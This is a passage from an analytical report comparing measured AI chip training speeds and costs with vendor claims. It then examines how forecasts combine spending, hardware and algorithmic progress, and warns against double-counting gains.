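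Rubin's first measured training results came in November 2026, in version 6.1 of MLPerf Training. Nvidia (2026) compares them with GB300 results from the same round, using equal numbers of GPUs:

| Test | GPUs | Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 | 2× |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1 | 72 | 1.5× |
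| Qwen3.5 397B reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4, a recommendation model | 128 | 1.4× |

The DeepSeek-V3 times were 4.14 and 8.03 minutes, so the unrounded gain is 1.94 times. The results are close to chuanli11's earlier guess of 1.5 to 2 times for most existing programs.

The launch claim may have used the older GB200 as its baseline. CoreWeave, which submitted results for both chips, trained DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast on 256 Rubins as on 256 GB200s, and Llama 3.1 8B 1.9 times as fast on 72 Rubins as on 72 GB200s. The claim could also include a gain from using a smaller cluster, where chips spend less time communicating. Even so, a fourfold gain looks optimistic for models of DeepSeek-V3's size.

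Rubin will probably get faster. Nvidia reports that newer software has already shortened Rubin's times on three of the tests, although these reruns are unverified.

### Google's scaling claim

Google reports that 8,192 of its Ironwood chips completed the DeepSeek-V3 test in 1.70 minutes, and that the system scaled with 96 percent efficiency up to 4,096 chips. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists the times for three system sizes in *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. Doubling from 2,048 chips to 4,096 cut the time from 5.03 minutes to 2.62, which is 96 percent of the ideal gain. Doubling again to 8,192 made the test only 1.54 times as fast, or 77 percent of the ideal. Google's claim is accurate, but the 96 percent figure doesn't cover the 8,192-chip system that produced the fastest time. Some of the efficiency lost at that size is specific to the test, which leaves each chip very little work.

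At all three sizes, Ironwood was 10 to 19 percent faster than the GB300 entries from the June round, but Google had five more months to tune its software. In the November round, Nvidia's largest GB300 system used about 236 GPU-hours and Google's largest Ironwood system used 232 chip-hours, so the two were nearly equal.

| Chips | Vendor's claim | Workload and conditions | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
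| H100 and A100 | Up to 9× as fast | 395-billion mixture-of-experts model, about 8,000 GPUs, 8-bit on the H100 | 3.7–5.0× on GPT-3 (estimate) |
| GB200 and H100 | 4× as fast | 1.8-trillion mixture-of-experts model, about 32,800 GPUs, 8-bit | 2.8× on DeepSeek-V3 |
| Rubin and Blackwell | A quarter as many GPUs | Mixture-of-experts models | 1.9× the GB300 and 2.7× the GB200 on DeepSeek-V3 |
| Google Ironwood | 96% scaling efficiency | DeepSeek-V3, 2,048 to 4,096 chips | 77% from 4,096 to 8,192 chips |

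### SemiAnalysis's tests of the H100

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of what training costs on recent chips. SemiAnalysis measured the effect of Nvidia's software by training GPT-3 on 128 H100s with different versions of it.

| Measure | January 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MFU in 16-bit | 34% | 54% |
| MFU in 8-bit | 29.5% | 39.5% |
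| Cost per million tokens in 8-bit | $0.72 | $0.54 |
| Cost of 300 billion tokens in 8-bit | $218,000 | $162,000 |

Software alone made 16-bit training 57 percent faster and 8-bit training 34 percent faster. Nvidia's engineers wrote better routines for multiplying matrices and reduced the share of each GPU that handles communication. The costs are based on $1.42 per GPU-hour, which is what an owner pays, without a cloud company's profit.

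With the December software, each token took an estimated 2.46 joules at 8-bit precision and 3.63 at 16-bit. These figures include the GPU, the rest of the computer, the network, storage and the building's overheads. They work out to a total of about 1,800 watts per GPU, more than 2.5 times the H100's own power rating.

Larger models cost more per token. For every million tokens, training Llama 3 405B in 16-bit on 2,304 H100s cost $1.95 and used 8.8 million joules. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would cost about $29 million. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) stayed near 54 percent as the cluster grew from 576 GPUs to 2,304. For Llama 3 70B in 8-bit, MFU fell from 38.1 percent on 64 GPUs to 35.5 percent on 2,048, so the same training would take about 7 percent more GPU-hours on the larger cluster.

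These tests weren't fully independent, because SemiAnalysis used Nvidia's benchmarking scripts and results from Nvidia's own H100 cluster. It describes the results as reference speeds that cloud companies should try to match, and customers may get lower speeds. Meta's MFU for Llama 3 405B was 41 percent on 16,000 H100s, and at that rate the $29 million would become $38 million. Patel and Nishball also say that H100s on an older Google Cloud service had about 10 percent lower MFU than average on models the size of Llama 70B, and 15 to 20 percent lower on a mixture-of-experts model.

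### When the GB200 became worth its price

In August 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that a GB200 rack cost 1.6 to 1.7 times as much per GPU to buy as an H100 server, including networking and storage. The total cost of ownership, which adds electricity and other running costs, was about 1.6 times as high per GPU. Each GB200 GPU therefore had to train more than about 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to save money.

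GB200 racks had serious reliability problems, and according to Patel and Nishball, nobody had yet completed a large training run on them. The copper connections that link a rack's 72 GPUs were unreliable even after long trial runs, and operators had poor tools for finding the faults. The study's comparison therefore counts downtime and lost engineering time as costs. Patel and Nishball expected the software to improve considerably by the end of the year.

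If a GB200-hour costs 1.6 times as much as an H100-hour, the GB200 must train more than 1.6 times as fast to be cheaper. The speedup in Nvidia's March 2026 Megatron Core report is well above that threshold. At those speeds and $1.42 per H100-hour, training DeepSeek-V3 costs about 28 cents per million tokens on the H100 and 16 cents on the GB200. The GB200 could lose 44 percent of its time to failures before the H100 became cheaper, even if the H100 lost none.

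*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Microsoft Azure used 10,240 GB200s and Nvidia used 10,240 GB300s in the November MLPerf round. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. These sizes don't show how often the clusters fail during weeks of training.

### Old software and new chips

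The apparent gain from a new chip depends heavily on when each chip was tested. The table uses Nvidia's speed figures for DeepSeek-V3, in trillions of FLOP/s per GPU.

| Newer chip | Older chip | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| GB200, early result: 606 | H100, March 2026: 368 | 1.6× |
| GB200, March 2026: 1,048 | H100, March 2026: 368 | 2.8× |

The GB200 would barely have paid for itself based on its early result, and losing 3 percent of its time would have eliminated the advantage. Nvidia used the same result as the baseline for its inflated claim, described earlier, of a threefold gain for the GB300. Some of the GB200's later improvement may come from different settings as well as better software.

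Early tests understate a chip partly because each generation has a different bottleneck. On H100s, sending DeepSeek-V3's tokens between servers would take nearly half of each training step with standard software, so Nvidia's engineers ran other computations during the transfers. The GB200's links removed most of that delay. The main limit was then the CPU, which couldn't issue instructions fast enough to keep the GPU busy, so the engineers recorded long sequences of instructions in advance. The GB200's larger memory also let them split the model into fewer stages. A program tuned for the H100 would have missed most of these gains.

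Some programs won't run on a new chip at all. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that engineers had to rewrite Hopper's low-level routines for Blackwell, whereas Rubin can run Blackwell's. Early Rubin results therefore probably understate the chip's performance less than early Blackwell results did, although Rubin still needs its own tuning to reach full speed.

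Software updates also keep making the older chip faster. According to Hardwareluxx, they sped up unchanged Nvidia systems by 20 to 85 percent in the November MLPerf round, depending on the test, and AMD systems by about 20 percent. These gains eventually slow. In SemiAnalysis's tests of Llama 3 8B, the H100 improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025, almost two years after companies began installing it in large numbers.

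A buyer should compare both chips with current software. Comparing them at the same length of time after each one's launch may help predict the eventual gain, since a new chip's software has more room to improve, but it overstates what the buyer would get today.

### Why Rubin's inference gains are larger

Rubin's most impressive figures measure inference (running a finished model), not training speed. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that Rubin reached up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput in MLPerf Inference v6.1. Memory bandwidth often limits the speed of text generation, and Rubin has 2.8 times as much of it as the GB300.

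Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubin delivers 5 times the GB200's performance per dollar and 5.4 times its performance per megawatt when running the model DeepSeek R1. CoreWeave supplied the Rubin measurements from a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis hadn't verified them. For current Blackwell systems, SemiAnalysis used its own test results.

Although the article's summary names the GB200 as the baseline, its detailed comparison gives the fivefold gain over the GB300, at 300 tokens per second for each user. The GB200 can't reach that speed, and the GB300 can barely do so, which inflates the ratio. At slower speeds, the savings over the GB200 are smaller:

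| Tokens per second for each user | Saving over GB200 with July 2026 software | Saving over GB200 with 2025 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | About 1.5× | Slightly over 2× at low speeds |
| 200 | 3× | 5× |

A recent claim by Nvidia may have a similar weakness. Koparkar reports a provisional result in which Rubin chips delivered more than 10 times the GB300's throughput per watt on Kimi K3, a large open model, when each user received at least 50 tokens per second. The GB300s were probably near their limit in that test, since 48 of them handled only 48 requests at once, while 32 Rubins handled 1,024.

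Differences in number format can inflate inference claims as well. When Nvidia advertised a 30-fold gain for the GB200 over the H200, an improved Hopper chip, it used 4-bit numbers for the GB200 and 8-bit numbers for the H200. In *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, Patel and Nishball (2024) removed that difference in a simulation, and the gain fell to about 18-fold. With shorter prompts and longer answers, it was less than 8-fold.

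Faster inference speeds up only the part of a reinforcement-learning run that generates rollouts. This may be why Rubin's gain over the GB300 was just 1.4 times on MLPerf's reinforcement-learning test.

### From speed to cost

To convert a speedup into a cost, one needs the hourly price of each chip and the share of time it spends on useful work:

cost = productive GPU-hours ÷ share of time productive × price per GPU-hour.

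Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a GB300 costs $2.36 per hour, and a Rubin $3.57. Suppose a training run needs 1 million productive hours on GB300s, and Rubin is 1.94 times as fast, as in the DeepSeek-V3 test. Suppose also, for illustration, that the mature GB300 system loses 5 percent of its time to failures and restarts, and the new Rubin system loses 20 percent.

| | GB300 | Rubin |
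|---|---|---|
| Productive GPU-hours | 1,000,000 | 515,000 |
| Cost with no lost time | $2.36 million | $1.84 million |
| Total GPU-hours, including lost time | 1,053,000 | 644,000 |
| Cost including lost time | $2.48 million | $2.30 million |

Rubin's 94 percent gain in speed cuts costs by 22 percent before accounting for failures and by 7 percent after. If Rubin lost more than 26 percent of its time to failures, it would be the more expensive choice.

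If neither chip loses any time, Rubin has to be about 1.5 times as fast as the GB300 to break even. Of the seven MLPerf tests, Rubin is well above that level only on DeepSeek-V3. It is below that level on two tests and between 1.5 and 1.6 times as fast on the other four. Rubin may lose less time than in this example, because Ibarra and colleagues expect its simpler, cable-free design and Nvidia's experience with Blackwell to make installation easier. The estimates exclude the cloud company's profit, so a developer who rents chips would need to use actual rental prices instead.

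## How data, algorithm and chip gains combine in forecasts

Forecasters of AI progress combine larger budgets, better chips and better methods by multiplying them. For a single training run,

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × compute multiplier.

Physical training compute is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar, which depends on what chips cost, how fast they are and how well the developer uses them. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute multiplier, which covers gains from algorithms, text and environments together. If spending, FLOP per dollar and the compute multiplier each grow by a constant ratio every year, effective compute grows each year by the product of the three ratios.

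### One year of growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth in training costs at 3.5× a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49×. Multiplied together, these rates imply that physical compute grows 5.2× a year. That is close to the dashboard's separate estimate of 5× for frontier language models, although the figures cover different periods.

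Growth in the compute multiplier, which Anson Ho calls software progress, is much less certain. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier, lower estimate of about 3×. The table combines each of these rates with the 5.2× for physical compute.

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
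|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 2.9 years |
| 3× | 16× | 2.5 years |
| 10× | 52× | 1.7 years |
| 50× | 261× | 1.2 years |

Errors in the three factors multiply. A forecaster who overestimates each factor by 20 percent overestimates one year's growth by 73 percent (1.2³) and three years' growth about fivefold (1.2⁹). In practice, nearly all the uncertainty comes from software. The top of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for chips is 1.2 times the bottom, while the top of Ho's interval for software is 25 times the bottom. At a constant rate, software progress alone could range from 8× to 125,000× over three years.

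The 5× trend in training compute already includes the gains from better chips, so multiplying it by 1.49 for those chips is a common mistake that counts the gains twice.

### The trend in chip prices

To estimate the chip trend, Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided the total by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 36 to 66 percent.

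Growth was uneven, at only 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100 percent a year as Blackwell chips took over. At the end of 2025, GB200s delivered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as H100s, and GB300s delivered 2.33 times as much. A one-year forecast therefore depends on whether a new chip generation is due, while the average rate is more useful for a five-year forecast.

These are peak speeds and chip purchase prices, excluding servers, electricity and lost time. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what they cost those companies, so they look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

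Epoch AI also multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the number format it uses, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training may therefore increase FLOP per dollar by more than the 1.49× figure. A forecaster can include that gain in FLOP per dollar, but shouldn't count it again as an improvement in methods.

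### Inferring software progress from old models

Nobody can look up the compute multiplier of a whole industry, so researchers infer it from models that developers have already published. Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's loss on standard collections of news or encyclopedia text. They took an ordinary scaling law and let every token become more valuable as time passed:

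effective tokens = D × e^(g × (Y − Y₀)).

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g is the rate of improvement that best fits the data. Parameters have a similar formula with their own rate. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates add. For example, if effective tokens doubled every 12 months and effective parameters every 28 months, effective compute would double every 1 ÷ (1/12 + 1/28) = 8.4 months.

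That is also the paper's central estimate, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. It equals a gain of 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, though the data contained no direct example of a gain even half that large. Physical compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same period. The method also can't separate better algorithms from better data, since either would make a token appear more valuable.

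A simpler approach is to pick a level of ability and measure how much less compute later models needed to reach it. This makes fewer assumptions but usually leaves only a few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, which would compound to a gain of about 244 million times (5¹²) in a year.

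Benchmarks also become too easy within a few years, which makes long comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(a × (model's ability − benchmark's difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a sets how quickly scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that took both. The drawback is that a single number has to represent all of a model's abilities.

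Ho's review for Epoch AI collects the resulting rates, along with estimates by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64×, with updated data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on the method | 2–400× across all methods |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2–200× |
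| Anson Ho, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and measure different things. The 2024 figure is for pre-training and is based on loss. Most of the others are based on benchmarks, which developers may train for, and include some post-training. Developers rarely publish their post-training compute, so nobody has a reliable trend for that stage. Some estimates also include distilled models without counting the compute used for their teacher models.

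Ho's 10× estimate is a personal judgement that tries to account for all stages of training, and Ho admits it could change from one day to the next. A comparison of two models gives some direct support for rapid progress. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho calculates that this improvement implies a training-efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

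### Whitfill's objection

The 2024 method treats every developer in a given year as equally skilled. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some developers have better methods than others, which affects how much data and compute they choose to use.

Suppose two laboratories release equally good models in the same year. One has better methods and trains on 1 trillion tokens, while the other needs 4 trillion to match it. A statistician who can't observe the difference in methods will see that four times the data brought no improvement, and conclude that data matters little. When later models trained on more data turn out better, the statistician will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which represents software progress in the statistical model.

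The bias can also go the other way. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the statistician will attribute gains from their methods to data and underestimate software progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year appeared as 93 percent when the bias was upward and 16.5 percent when it was downward. The size of the bias depends on the assumed differences between laboratories.

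Whitfill also compares estimates of the exponent that relates loss to data, which is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the 2024 paper. Since the rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, the paper's estimated rate could be nine times too high. Dividing the growth rate by nine turns 3× a year into 3^(1/9), or about 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the size of its models. Ho, the paper's lead author, considers the objection potentially devastating but still thinks severalfold progress each year is likely, because different methods and individual cases support that view.

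### Progress that needs more compute

The LSTM comparison described earlier comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with and without particular changes, such as newer optimizers and ways of representing word order. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7× over the LSTM, but applying the changes together produced a gain of 7.9×.

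The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so they also extended its curve and the LSTM's to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The total gain there was 3,360×:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× |
| Dividing compute better between parameters and tokens | 3.7× |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88 percent of the total. Over 11 years, 3,360× is about 2.1× a year.

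The curves extend almost five orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and by the 6ND rule the largest run would have used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the difference between the two slopes were 25 percent larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. Those totals correspond to yearly rates of 1.8× and 2.6×, so the uncertainty matters less to a forecaster than the range of totals suggests. The researchers also had much less published experience to draw on in tuning LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

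If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the factors in the effective-compute formula aren't independent. Some of the progress that seems to come from new inventions would instead come from two old ones, whose benefit grows as budgets rise. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. For the same series of increasingly large modern transformers, they calculate progress of 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs and none compared with an ordinary transformer.

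This matters most in forecasts where physical compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with a deliberately extreme formula,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100 while A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 200, nothing happens, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. The usual formula, A × T, would predict another doubling. Real progress is probably somewhere in between, so a forecaster who models a shortage of chips should lower the rate of software progress too.

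### Data against training recipes

None of these estimates measures the contribution of data directly. An experiment published in September 2026 measured it by combining training recipes and text collections from different years. The recipes, which covered model design, optimizers and other settings, ranged from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, a small set of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained models with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

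At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7×. Multiplying these gives about 44×, but comparing the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 recipe and data showed a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. The reported range for the yearly rate, 1.49× to 1.65×, corresponds to 11× to 20× over six years.

They nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. Their evidence is that adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects can add up in benchmark scores even when the compute multipliers aren't independent and can't simply be multiplied together. Suppose a better recipe always adds 2 points. With old data, a model gains 1 point for each doubling of compute, so the recipe is worth two doublings, or 4×. With better data, each doubling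 adds 2 points, so the same recipe is worth only 2×. The 88 percent figure also comes from a single run of each combination at one compute budget.

For a forecast of effective compute, 15× is the better figure because it measures the whole change. It is about a third of the product of the separate gains, and in the LSTM study 7.9× was also about a third of 21.7×. When developers report many small multipliers, multiplying them all together would probably overstate the combined gain too.

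The experiment is a limited guide to large models. It tested better selection and cleaning of web text, but no synthetic data, expert-written data or environments. Small models may benefit more from careful filtering because they can absorb less. A large model would have to repeat a small, clean collection many times. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in English, which may favor models trained on educational web pages. The researchers also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, which a test at a fixed budget can't show.

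### What drives the gains

Ho thinks Beren Millidge makes the best argument for the importance of data. Millidge thinks better data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on raw web text, but now they spend heavily on processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Model designs have changed fairly little by comparison. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so progress of 10× a year would make it about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that design changes could account for that, but isn't sure that data explains the rest, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress.

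Steven Byrnes gives a lower estimate for algorithms in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Byrnes accepts that the transformer and the better division of compute were major advances, but estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 together gave less than a 10× gain, or about 30 percent a year. The estimate is informal, and Byrnes has never trained a language model. It also leaves out methods for handling long texts, which Byrnes considers important but can't quantify.

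As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests how the reduction might divide up, and the last column shows where each part belongs in the effective-compute formula:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Factor in the formula |
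|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | FLOP per dollar |
| Making better use of the hardware | 2.5× | FLOP per dollar |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Compute multiplier |
| Better data | 8× | Compute multiplier |

The guesses show that Byrnes's view could fit the facts, but they don't test it. If the guesses are right, the compute multiplier grew 40-fold, or 1.7× a year, while the cost of training fell by a factor of 2.5 a year.

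The positions differ less than they seem to. Byrnes also gives data the largest share of the saving on nanochat, and in the 2026 experiment data gave a 12.0× gain, compared with 3.7× from recipes. At small scales, data looks like the larger source of recent gains. Nobody has published a comparable experiment at the scale of the largest models, where the transformer's growing advantage could reduce data's share.

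### Counting a gain twice

The 2.5× annual fall in cost in the nanochat example partly reflects cheaper chips. A forecaster who treated it all as software progress and then multiplied it by the growth in chip performance per dollar would count the chip gains twice.

Utilization causes a similar problem. In an example from Byrnes, a developer buys more chips, and utilization drops from 60 to 40 percent because the larger system spends more time communicating. Engineers then restore it to 60 percent, which the company might call a 1.5× gain. But if a forecast assumes 60 percent utilization throughout, the added chips already account for all of the growth in compute, so including the 1.5× would count it twice. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of about 4× a year for algorithmic progress includes gains of this kind.

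The price of using a model is an even less direct measure of a compute multiplier. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13× a year. The rate starts at 75× a year and slows to 4.7× after two years. They suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, so some of the early fall could come from shrinking profit margins.

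A fall in price can reveal little about training. Suppose the price of a given ability falls tenfold in a year, while chips become 1.5 times as cost-effective, the seller halves its markup, and a smaller model distilled from a larger one does the same work with 30 percent of the computation. Together these changes account for the whole fall (1.5 × 2 × 3.3 ≈ 10), even though nobody has found a more efficient way to train the larger model.

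*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these causes. It found that the price of a given score fell 5× to 10× a year for the most cost-effective models. Looking only at open models, which should have small markups because any cloud company can offer them, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices left a gain of about 3× a year. This matches the old estimate for training, but probably by coincidence, because the new figure measures the efficiency of running models. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of this gain.

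### A speedup is not a yearly rate

The speedups in earlier sections compare one method or chip with another and do not measure change over time. A forecaster who uses them as annual growth rates assumes that developers will find an equally large improvement every year.

A developer can get BeyondWeb's speedup of about 7× over lightly filtered web text only once. A forecast that treated it as a yearly rate would reach 7³, or 343×, after three years, which is 49 times too high. Even a single 7× gain would be too high for most developers, because they already use better data than the baseline. Multiplying the 7× by Ho's 10× a year would also be wrong, because Ho's figure already includes gains from better data.

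The error is easy to miss because 7× is well within Ho's range for software progress. But a single dataset is no evidence that progress will continue at that rate.

The GB200 trains 2.8 times as fast as the H100 in measurements, compared with the 4 times that Nvidia claims. It also costs 1.6 times as much to own, so the gain per dollar is about 1.75×. The GB200 reached the market in volume roughly two years after the H100, which makes the yearly gain per dollar about 1.3×.

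| Assumption | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Data speedup of 7×, applied once | 7× | 7× |
| Data speedup of 7×, every year | 7× | 343× |
| Chip performance per dollar, at Epoch AI's rate | 1.5× | 3.3× |
| Chip claim of 4×, every year | 4× | 64× |

With both mistakes, the forecast for the third year is about 950 times too high, even if the 7× gain itself is real.
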